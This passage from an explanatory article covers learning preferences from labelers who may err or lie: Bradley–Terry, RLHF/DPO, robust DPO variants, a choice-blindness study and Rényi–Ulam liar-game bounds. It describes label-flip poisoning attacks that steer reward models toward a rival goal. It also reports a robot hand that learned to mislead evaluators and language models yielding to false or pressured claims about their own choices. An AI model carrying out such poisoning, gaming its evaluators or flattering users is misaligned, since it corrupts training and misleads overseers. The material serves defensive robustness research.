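# Learning preferences from labelers who may lie: worst-case and random error models

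## What is preference elicitation, and in what ways can labelers be wrong?

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what someone wants by asking them questions. Usually, the person compares two options and says which they prefer. Given enough answers, a computer can estimate a goal that the person could not have written down as a rule. The technique matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train language models such as ChatGPT partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. Robots and recommendation systems can also learn from such choices.

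People sometimes give wrong answers because they misclick, get tired or misread the screen, and a few have reasons to mislead. Most methods for learning from comparisons treat wrong answers as random errors that average out with more data. A separate area of mathematics, which studies how to search using answers from someone who may lie, treats them as chosen by an opponent. The two assumptions lead to different methods and guarantees, so it matters which one fits the labelers.

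### Inferring a goal from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots to do things that people can recognize but struggle to specify, such as a backflip. A contractor watched two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. The researchers used these choices to train a neural network as a reward function, which scores the robot's behavior. The robot practised to raise its score, and the contractor compared new clips. A choice typically took three to five seconds, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach the new behaviors.

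The *labeler* is the person choosing between clips. A labeler can also be an AI model, since many developers now use models to produce preference data. The *questioner* is the learning system, which picks the questions and infers the goal. It chooses among *candidate goals*, which are reward functions or rankings that might describe what the labeler wants. A *preference query* is one comparison put to the labeler, and the *query complexity* of the task is the number of queries the questioner needs to find the right goal, or one close enough. Researchers try to keep this number low because human answers are slow and expensive.

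Suppose a household robot has 1,024 candidate goals, one for each combination of its owner's fixed preferences on ten either-or matters, such as whether it should work quietly or fast (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The robot shows the owner two clips that differ only in noise and speed. If the owner picks the quiet one, half of the candidates drop out and 512 remain. The next answer leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Nine answers would not be enough, because nine two-way answers can produce only 512 different records, so some goals would share a record. The questioner can fix all ten questions in advance (batch questioning) or choose each after seeing the earlier answers (adaptive questioning). Both methods need ten questions if the labeler is truthful, and any further questions are there to protect against false answers.

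In practice, questions seldom split the candidates so evenly. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, train a network to predict, for each candidate goal, which of two robot trajectories a person with that goal would prefer. The labeler's answer then separates the candidates for which the network predicted that answer from the rest. How evenly they split depends on which pairs of trajectories are available. Ideally, the questioner could ask a *subset question*, "Is the true goal in this set?", about any set, but people usually cannot answer such questions about their own preferences. When goals vary continuously, the questioner cannot count candidates and instead shrinks a region of possible goals. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) calls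 this region an ambiguity set and uses what is left of it to design each new query, such as a choice between two investment funds.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Halving assumes that the labeler always picks the option with the higher reward. The standard statistical model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, assumes only that they tend to. If option A has reward r(A) and option B has reward r(B), then

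P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, often written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine differences in reward. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

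In this model, wrong answers cluster where the options are close. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), on weighing competing outcomes in transplant policy, also predicts that human answers are noisiest between options of nearly equal value. But under the formula, the error rate approaches zero as the difference grows, while people sometimes press the wrong key even on easy questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the error rate is 5% on even the most obvious pair.

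The model also guides the choice of questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has a robot assume a Bradley–Terry labeler and pick the query whose answer it expects to be most informative about the reward. It also models which features the person attends to, since someone who never looked at the robot's speed reveals nothing about how much they value it.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of preference queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next they collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that yields a single score. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the chosen answer's score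 above the rejected one's. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model as it was at the start of this step. People judge only a small part of what the model produces in this last step. The reward model scores the rest, and any errors it learned from people's labels affect those scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a remedy for RLHF's complexity and instability. DPO takes as an answer's reward β·log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly training ties the two together. Putting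 this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each pair:

−log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

Minimizing the loss shifts probability toward chosen answers, relative to the reference model. The method still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and therefore that wrong labels occur at random.

### Two ways of keeping score

Query complexity is the number of questions a learner asks. *Regret* is the total value that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would have earned over the rounds of a task, minus the total value that the learner's own choices earned. If the best policy earns 10 points in each of three rounds and the learner earns 7, 9 and 10, its regret is 4. Confusing two goals that call for the same behavior adds no regret, although a learner that had to name the exact goal would have failed. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour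 (2025) use both measures in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They bound the regret of one algorithm, then build a second that needs fewer queries because it gathers them in batches.

One more quantity comes from information theory. The *binary entropy* of a probability p is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

and it measures, in bits, how uncertain a yes-or-no event is. Suppose a labeler errs at random with probability p. Then H(p) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is true. For an error rate of one in ten, H(0.1) ≈ 0.47. For a labeler who tosses a coin, H(0.5) = 1, the largest value there is.

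### Five kinds of error

In the ten-question scheme for the household robot, one false answer at any step eliminates the true goal. No one can detect the mistake from the other nine answers, because every possible record of ten answers fits exactly one candidate.

Doubtful answers are common in practice. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labelers agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 comparisons (39%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, as probably mislabeled. These figures combine all causes of doubtful answers, including honest differences of taste, so a questioner who knows only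 the rate of bad answers does not know which kinds of error to defend against.

Calling an answer wrong also assumes there is a true goal that implies the other answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that such a goal always exists. They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people asked the same political question months apart answered more or less at random, apparently because they had no opinion. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, reflect stable preferences. The definitions below apply to those comparisons.

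A *random slip* is a mistake made by chance, as when the robot's owner prefers the quiet clip but presses the wrong key. The model fixes the probability of a slip, either as one rate for all questions or, as in Bradley–Terry, at a level that depends on how close the options are. Slips are also independent, so a wrong answer to one question doesn't make a wrong answer to the next more likely, and a repeated question has its own independent chance of error.

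With *a fixed number of chosen lies*, an adversary chooses which answers are false, up to a limit of k. If the owner answers twenty questions and an intruder can flip three of the recorded answers, the intruder will look for the three that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker of this type, who may swap the chosen and rejected answers in at most K pairs of a dataset. The defender knows the limit but not which pairs were swapped. The Rényi–Ulam game is a version of twenty questions with the same rule, in which the answerer may lie a limited number of times. The model is useful even when nobody is malicious, because a guarantee against the worst placement of k false answers also covers k honest mistakes.

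An adversary may instead have *a fixed share of chosen lies*, a fraction r of all the answers. For example, a company might send its comparisons to online workers, with a rival controlling a tenth of the answers. The rival can then tell two lies in twenty answers, or a hundred in a thousand. The adversary still chooses which answers are lies, but the number allowed grows with the number of questions, so the questioner cannot exhaust it by asking more. When the number of questions is fixed in advance, limiting the share of lies is equivalent to limiting their number, and writers switch between the two. Ren and colleagues define the Rényi–Ulam game by a given percentage of wrong answers and then compute with a maximum number.

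A *strategic misreport* comes from a labeler who wants a particular outcome. Suppose three colleagues share a writing assistant and prefer answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. The system estimates each person's preferred length and uses the average, 300. If the third colleague answers every comparison as someone who wanted 1,500 words would, the average becomes 600, the length they wanted. A strategic labeler controls the errors in their own answers but not in anyone else's. There is no set budget for lies, but a labeler who gains nothing by lying has no reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models such a labeler as answering from a false reward function instead of their true one. A system is strategyproof if no labeler can do better this way than by answering truthfully.

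A *systematic error* is unintentional. It depends on the question and on the conditions under which people answer, and many labelers may share it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move into the viewer's line of sight to the object, which looked the same as moving toward it. Anyone watching from that angle would have made the same mistake, even on a second viewing, so the error was also *persistent*, meaning that it stays the same when the question is repeated. Lambert lists milder cases from language models, including labelers' preference for long answers, flattery and a good opening.

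It can be hard to tell from the labels alone whether an error is random or systematic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers working under sustained stress may drift in their judgments. The drift would average out if each person varied independently around a stable preference, but if bad conditions pushed a whole workforce the same way, the reward model would learn the error. This is still a hypothesis, though they have a plan for testing it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some verdicts, but they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which independent errors around a stable preference would not do.

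## Why do methods built for random errors fail against chosen ones?

Random errors are spread across all the questions, so with enough answers, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones on almost every question. An adversary can instead put every lie on the same question, or on the few comparisons that most affect the result.

### Majority votes

Suppose the household robot's owner gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, by chance. The robot asks each question five times and goes with the majority, which is wrong if at least three of the five answers are wrong. The chance of exactly three wrong answers is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.1%. Four wrong answers add 0.6% and five add 0.03%, for a total of about 6%. With fifteen repeats the chance of a wrong majority drops to 0.4%. It keeps shrinking roughly exponentially with more repeats, so the robot can reach any level of confidence if the owner is willing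 to keep answering.

Asking ten questions five times each gives 50 answers. At a 20% random error rate, about ten answers are wrong, and on average they reverse 0.6 of the ten majorities. An adversary needs only three lies to reverse one majority for certain, and one reversal is enough to lose the true goal. With ten lies, about as many as the random errors, the adversary can reverse three majorities.

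Asking each question more times raises the number of lies an adversary needs to reverse one question, but lowers the share of all answers that must be lies. With ten questions, the adversary needs eight lies in 150 answers (5.3%) at fifteen repeats, and 51 in 1,010 (5.05%) at 101 repeats. An adversary who controls 20% of the answers can reverse three of the ten questions whether each is asked five times or five thousand times.

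Statisticians often replace the vote with a likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record of answers if a given candidate goal were true. If errors are independent, the robot can compute it by multiplying 0.8 for every answer that fits the goal and 0.2 for every answer that contradicts it. Suppose the adversary tells three lies about one question and the owner answers everything else correctly. The true goal contradicts three answers, while the goal that differs from it only on that question contradicts two, so the false goal's likelihood is four times as high. If all 1,024 candidates started out equally probable, the robot assigns 79% probability to the false goal and 20% to the true one.

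A person looking at that record might get suspicious, since nine questions have unanimous answers and one splits three to two. The likelihood does not reflect this pattern, because with independent errors and an error rate fixed at 20%, the answers to the other nine questions carry no information about the tenth.

### Flips on clear-cut pairs

A reward model's training data rarely repeats the same comparison many times, so the model averages across different comparisons that share features such as length or politeness. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labelers make mistakes mainly between options with similar rewards, and at a reward difference of 5 they answer wrongly only about once in 150 times.

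This makes a flip on a clear-cut pair very influential. In training, a label that contradicts a fitted difference of d pushes it down with force σ(d), and a label that agrees pushes it up with force 1 − σ(d). At d = 5 the forces are 0.993 and 0.0067, so one flipped label cancels about 148 correct ones, compared with 1.2 at d = 0.2. If an adversary flips 5% of the answers about a pair whose true difference is 5, the fitted difference falls to 2.8. For a pair whose true difference is 0.2, the same share of flips lowers the fitted difference only to 0.18.

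An adversary can also distort predictions about pairs it never touched. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options. Two models have learned that people choose C over B 2% of the time. One has learned that they choose A over C 99.99% of the time, and the other 98.01%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that 99.5% of people prefer A to B, and the second predicts 50%. Flipping two answers in a hundred about A and C would be enough to turn the first model into the second.

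Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that in a simple case, independent random flips shrink all reward differences by the same factor, which preserves the ranking of the options. They take the reward to be a weighted sum of features, so a goal is a list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's direction determines which option wins, and its length determines how consistently. Given enough data and features spread evenly in all directions, random flips shorten the fitted arrow without turning it.

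An adversary can turn the fitted direction by flipping a chosen minority of labels. Suppose the adversary picks a rival goal and flips exactly the comparisons on which it disagrees with the true goal. The labels then look like honest answers from someone who holds the rival goal, apart from occasional slips, and the fit moves toward that goal. When the features are evenly spread, two directions 36 degrees apart disagree on 36/180 = 20% of comparisons. So an adversary who flips 20% of the labels can make a goal 36 degrees from the true one look like the true one, while the same number of random flips would leave the fitted direction unchanged.

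To measure how much the choice of flips matters, Yang and colleagues flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 real comparisons of Reddit posts and trained a simple linear form of DPO on the result. They then measured the trained policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on the clean labels, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The divergence was 0.041 with random flips and 0.155, nearly four times as much, when they flipped the pairs whose two answers differed most in their features. In a linear model, a flip shifts the training gradient in proportion to this feature difference, which an attacker can calculate before training starts.

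Some protection is easy to add. If the model assumes, as Christiano and colleagues did, that 10% of answers are random, the probability of a label that contradicts a difference of 5 rises from 0.7% to 5.6%. The label's force drops from 0.99 to 0.11, and it cancels about 17 correct labels instead of 148. This is still a random-noise model, but it limits the effect of any single flipped label.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

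Several methods for training language models start from one flip rate, ε, which applies to every comparison. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges each label. If L is the DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ is the loss on its reverse, cDPO minimizes (1 − ε)L + εL′. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this differs on average from the loss on clean labels. Their own method, rDPO, subtracts the second term and rescales:

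((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

At a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 4/3 and its reverse gets −1/3.

The formula works because its terms for the false label cancel on average. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is the true one and the formula applies as written. With probability ε, the label is reversed, and L and L′ swap. Averaged over the two cases, the loss on the true label has a weight of ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The questioner therefore minimizes the clean loss on average without knowing which labels are wrong. This takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

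Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped at random. A sentiment classifier gave rDPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. Luo and colleagues got a weaker result on general-purpose chat. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 comparisons at random and gave rDPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare answers from rDPO and plain DPO with those of a model trained by DPO on clean labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the flips had done no harm. As the flips increased, plain DPO's win rate fell from 45.9% to 34.5%, and rDPO's from 49.4% to 40.0%.

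The cancellation fails against chosen flips because it needs every comparison to have the same chance of being flipped. If an adversary flips every comparison of one kind, and that kind makes up 20% of the data, the flip rate is 100% for those comparisons and zero for the rest. On the flipped comparisons, rDPO puts a weight of 4/3 on the false label and −1/3 on the true one, so it pushes toward the wrong answer harder than plain DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this effect on individual flipped pairs. They argue that such pairs are in the minority, so the average push is in the right direction, which is a fair defense as long as the flips are random.

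The simulations by Luo and colleagues show how much the type of flip matters. The table gives the average angle, in radians, between the fitted goal and the true one. In the middle column, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. In the last column, they occurred only in pairs whose rewards differed by at least 3.5.

| Method | Random flips (10–40% of labels) | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature (10–40%) | Flips on clear-cut pairs (5–10%) |
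|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to corrected labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry fit | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Likelihood that includes a flip rate | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
| Separate weight for each label | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

rDPO leaves the direction almost exactly where the plain fit put it. It does restore some of the lost length, which brings the overall error under random flips down from 0.632 to 0.406. Flips on clear-cut pairs are conspicuous, and the last three methods repair most of the damage from them. None of the methods does much about flips that follow a feature, even though nobody designed those flips to do the most harm possible.

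The last row is Luo and colleagues' method, which starts from an ordinary fit and then discounts or reverses the labels that this fit contradicts. In their chat experiment, its win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at every rate of random flips, although it caught only about 30% of the flipped labels and also flagged 11% to 13% of the good ones. But if an adversary has already turned the starting fit toward a rival goal, that fit will mostly contradict honest labels, and Luo and colleagues say that the method then stays near the wrong direction.

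Detecting flipped labels also has a proven limit, even for a questioner who knows the true goal. If the questioner has one label for a comparison and considers a flip as likely as not, the best possible guess about whether someone flipped it is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the reward difference. That is 27% at a difference of 1 and 3% at 3.5.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that assuming the same flip rate for all comparisons is unrealistic, since long or confusing answers are harder to judge. They estimate a separate rate for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how far apart the model's implied rewards are. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training reverses the label. This suits tired or distracted labelers, whose mistakes plausibly follow such features. They also mention malicious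 changes to the labels as a source of flips, but an attacker can flip the labels on pairs that look easy on all three measures.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats bad labels as rare outliers and gives each comparison its own correction, which is zero for most of them. On simulated robot tasks, this method did better than the standard loss with random, short-sighted and irrational labelers, except in one setting where only 6.25% of the labels were corrupted. According to Luo and colleagues, however, its guarantee requires the share of bad labels to shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a rival who controls a tenth of the answers however large the dataset is.

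*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows a fraction ε of the data to be corrupted, instead of assuming that labels flip at random. Its algorithm, which uses the idea behind the table's fifth row, searches for a reward function together with the 1 − ε share of the comparisons that the function fits best. This works when the flipped labels stand out from the rest, so an adversary has good reason to choose flips that are consistent with one another.

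### The choice-blindness study

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice flips when looking over their own answers, which would give a questioner a way to catch them. Failing to notice that someone has switched the outcome of one's choice is called *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, from 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and caught only 13% of the switches on the spot.

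Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each read 20 pairs of AI answers from the HH-RLHF dataset and picked the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, participants saw a new page with a single answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It carried no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

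Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. In 21% of the swaps, they defended the answer they had rejected, citing things that only it contained. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. In another 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons matched the original choice, so people seemed to remember something of it even though they didn't object. The remaining reasons were too vague to match to either answer.

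The experiment suggests that labelers reviewing their own labels would often miss a flip already in the record, whether it came from tampering or a software fault. They might catch more if they could see both answers again. The experiment does not measure how often labels get swapped in practice, and a labeler who fails to notice a swap has not given a wrong label.

AI labelers did better at this, but only under some conditions. Wu told fifteen language models, in a neutral tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Several relied on their earlier explanation still being in the conversation. When the conversation showed only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly and urged the model to reconsider, the median model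 gave in 91% of the time.

In the second half of the study, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, after swapping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. With 10% swapped, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points with 20% swapped and by 4.5 with 30%, and with 50% it was no better than chance.

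The average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that for the smaller model the gap halves when 16.3% of the labels are swapped, and for the larger one when 32.6% are. We would expect this if random flips mostly shorten the arrow. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it barely moves while the gap closes, and a developer who checks accuracy alone could miss a lot of corruption. Wu found statistical tests that detect even 10% corruption, but they require several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

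The weaker signal matters when developers use the scores. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, and graded these selections with the model trained on unswapped labels. Selecting answers this way helped less as corruption increased and did not help at 50%. Yet for every corrupted model, the scores of the selected answers kept rising as the number of answers grew.

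Wu then chose which labels to swap, keeping the share at 30%. One version swapped the "easy" pairs, which had the largest score gaps, and the other swapped the "hard" pairs, which had the smallest. Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the easy ones left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from its clean version after hard swaps, compared with 23% after easy swaps and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

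This counts against the argument that clear-cut pairs are the dangerous ones, which would predict the opposite. Wu does not explain how the score gaps were calculated, so it is hard to know which pairs counted as easy. HH-RLHF may also have few pairs that are clear-cut in the Bradley–Terry sense, given that the dataset's creators agreed with its labelers only about 63% of the time, and a flip can cancel 148 correct labels only if the model has learned a difference as large as 5. A neural network can also learn exceptions that a linear model cannot. In Wu's experiment, as in those of Yang and Luo, the same number of flips did very different amounts of damage depending on where they fell. The worst place seems to depend on the model and the data, so a questioner cannot simply guard the clear-cut pairs and trust the rest.

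### The case for assuming random errors

Most labelers have no reason to mislead anyone, and the random-noise model describes honest mistakes reasonably well. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) says the most realistic attacker on preference data is arguably a malicious annotator who can change only the labels. This claim only compares possible attacks and does not show that any of them is common. Yang and colleagues describe their 30% attack as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

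A questioner can also limit an adversary's choices. For instance, assigning comparisons to labelers at random prevents a hostile labeler from choosing which comparisons to see, though the labeler still decides how to answer them.

A defense against chosen errors can make results worse when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues' defense, Trim-K Robust-DPO, discards the comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage. In their Reddit experiment, it cut the divergence under the worst-placed flips from 0.155 to 0.018. Applied at the same strength to clean data, it discarded 30% of the good comparisons and produced a divergence of 0.018, where plain DPO would have had none. Against random flips it hardly helped, reducing the divergence from 0.041 to 0.039. They found that the defense can do more harm than the attack when the attack budget is small.

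Correcting for random noise can also make an estimate worse when the labels contain far less noise than the method assumes. On clean labels in the simulations by Luo and colleagues, a plain fit had an overall error of 0.162, while rDPO, set up to expect flipped labels, had an error of 0.445.

The household robot needs ten answers from a truthful owner. If its only defense against lies is to repeat every question equally often, it must ask each one seven times to be safe against any three lies, so that the true answer still wins four to three if all three lies fall on the same question. That takes 70 answers. Protecting against k lies takes 10 × (2k + 1) answers.

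## How many questions are needed when at most k answers are lies?

Asking each of the robot's ten questions three times takes 30 answers and protects against one lie. Better-chosen questions give the same protection with 14 answers, which is the minimum. This result comes from the theory of a guessing game that mathematicians have studied since the 1960s.

### The Rényi–Ulam game

Both players know the number of candidates n, the number of questions q, and the maximum number of lies k. The answerer picks a candidate. The questioner asks subset questions, choosing each after hearing the earlier answers, and wins if only one candidate is still possible after the last answer. In preference learning, the candidates are goals, the answerer is a labeler, and an adversary can flip up to k of the labeler's answers.

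A winning strategy has to work no matter which answers are lies, so in the theory the answerer does not have to pick a candidate in advance. They can give any answers as long as at least one candidate would make no more than k of them false. If more than one such candidate remains at the end, the questioner loses, because the answerer could have had any of them in mind.

Alfréd Rényi described a game of this kind in 1961. Elwyn Berlekamp, who was studying communication over unreliable channels, worked out its central ideas in a 1968 paper. In his 1976 autobiography, Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if one answer may be false. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, say Ulam's book started their interest in the problem. According to Doerr, Lengler and Steurer, in *The Interval Liar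 Game*, most researchers long overlooked Rényi's work and named Ulam as the inventor. Papers on the game often call the questioner Paul, after Paul Erdős, and the answerer Carole, an anagram of "oracle".

### Counting the answers against each candidate

One contradicting answer is enough to rule out a candidate when every answer is true, but it takes k + 1 when up to k answers may be lies. The questioner therefore has to count the contradictions for each candidate. The *state* of the game is the list (x₀, x₁, …, xₖ), where xᵢ is the number of candidates that exactly i answers contradict. A "yes" to "Is the goal in this set?" adds one contradiction to every candidate outside the set, and a "no" adds one to every candidate inside it.

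Suppose the robot has 1,024 candidate goals and allows for one lie. The state starts at (1,024, 0). The first question, about noise, splits the goals in half, and either answer leads to (512, 512). The next question, about a different preference, splits both groups in half. Of the 512 goals with no contradictions, 256 now have one. Of the 512 that already had one, 256 now have two and are eliminated. That leaves (256, 512). After all ten questions the state is (1, 10), meaning that one goal fits every answer and ten others each differ from it on a single preference. The first goal is the right one if the owner has told the truth so far; otherwise, the right goal is one of the ten.

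### Berlekamp's volume

Of these eleven goals, the one that fits every answer takes two contradictions to rule out, while each of the other ten has already been contradicted once and takes only one more. Berlekamp's *volume*, which many papers call the weight, accounts for this difference by counting the ways the rest of the game could go.

Suppose j questions remain, and a candidate could still be the true goal after s more lies but not after s + 1. If it is the true goal, the adversary can tell no more lies in one way, one more lie in j ways, two more in C(j,2) ways, and so on, where C(j,t) is the number of ways to choose t questions out of j. The number of possible answer sequences for this candidate is therefore

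V(j,s) = C(j,0) + C(j,1) + … + C(j,s).

The volume of a state is the total over all candidates:

x₀·V(j,k) + x₁·V(j,k−1) + … + xₖ·V(j,0).

For the robot in state (1, 10) with four questions left, the volume is 1 × (1 + 4) + 10 × 1 = 15.

The volume obeys a conservation law: before any question, it equals the sum of the volumes of the two states that the question could lead to. To prove this, take a candidate that can survive s more contradictions. One of the two possible answers contradicts it and the other does not, so it contributes V(j−1,s−1) to one of the next states and V(j−1,s) to the other. Pascal's rule states that C(j,t) = C(j−1,t) + C(j−1,t−1). Adding this up for t from 0 to s gives

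V(j,s) = V(j−1,s) + V(j−1,s−1),

so the candidate's two contributions add up to its present one. (If s is 0, the contradicting answer removes the candidate, and V(j−1,−1) counts as zero.) Summing over all candidates proves the law. The questioner can decide how to divide the volume between "yes" and "no", but cannot change the total.

The law gives the answerer a simple strategy, which is always to choose the answer that leaves the larger volume. At least half then survives each question. If the game starts with a volume above 2^q, the volume after q questions is still above 1. With no questions left, every surviving candidate counts for exactly 1, so at least two candidates remain and the questioner has lost. Since all n candidates start without contradictions, the questioner cannot be sure of winning if

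n × [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)] > 2^q.

As with a truthful owner, no two goals can share a record of answers, but with lies each goal can produce many records.

For 1,024 goals, the sum in brackets must be at most 2^(q−10). If one lie is possible, the sum is q + 1, so 13 questions are too few (the sum is 14 and the limit is 8), but 14 satisfy the bound (15 against 16). For two lies, 17 questions are too few (154 against 128) and 18 satisfy the bound (172 against 256). For three lies, 20 are too few (1,351 against 1,024) and 21 satisfy it (1,562 against 2,048).

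### Fourteen questions for one lie

Passing the test does not prove that a strategy exists. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a strategy that meets the bound whenever the number of candidates is a power of 2. The strategy starts with the robot's ten ordinary questions and then finds the lie, if there was one.

The eleventh question to the owner can be "Are your recorded answers to questions 5 to 10 all correct?" If the owner says no, either one of those six answers is wrong, or the "no" is the lie and all ten answers are right. In each of these seven cases the owner has already used the one lie, so three more questions are always enough to determine which case is true.

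If the owner says yes, five goals remain possible: the one that fits all ten answers, and four that each differ from it on one of the first four questions. The twelfth question asks whether the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all correct. If the owner says no, four goals remain and the owner has no lies left, so two more questions identify the goal. If the owner says yes, only the first answer is in doubt, and the thirteenth question asks about it. If the owner confirms that answer, the search is over, which is how it ends when the owner is truthful. Otherwise, two goals remain, and a fourteenth question decides between them.

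The limit on lies must also cover the checking questions. Suppose an intruder flips one of the ten recorded answers, and the owner glances at the record and approves it. The robot then has two wrong answers, the flipped one and the approval, and may settle on the wrong goal. This is a realistic worry, since participants in Wu's choice-blindness study objected to only 9% of swapped answers. The robot would do better to ask about the preferences again without showing the owner the record.

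Dumitriu and Spencer (2002) describe a cruder two-phase method in *The Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*. The questioner asks the ten questions, then lists and numbers the eleven surviving goals. Four yes-or-no questions identify a number from the list, and each is asked three times to guard against a lie, for a total of 10 + 12 = 22 questions. The second phase treats all eleven goals as equally plausible and assumes the adversary still has every lie available, so it wastes some of what the first ten answers revealed. The method loses most of its advantage over plain repetition as the number of lies grows, because more goals survive the first phase (56 with two lies and 176 with three).

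| Lies allowed | Repeat all ten questions | Ask ten, then repeat on the survivors | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 21 |

The values in the last column are exact. *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* (Auletta, Negro and Parlati) reviews earlier proofs that a strategy meets the volume bound for two lies when n is a power of 2. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (Cicalese and Rossi, 2017) shows that the same is true for three lies for every power of 2 except 4, 8 and 32.

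The two-phase method needs fewer questions than repetition on large problems. With 100 either-or preferences and three lies, it needs 226 questions, while repetition needs 700. The fewest possible is 119.

### General formulas

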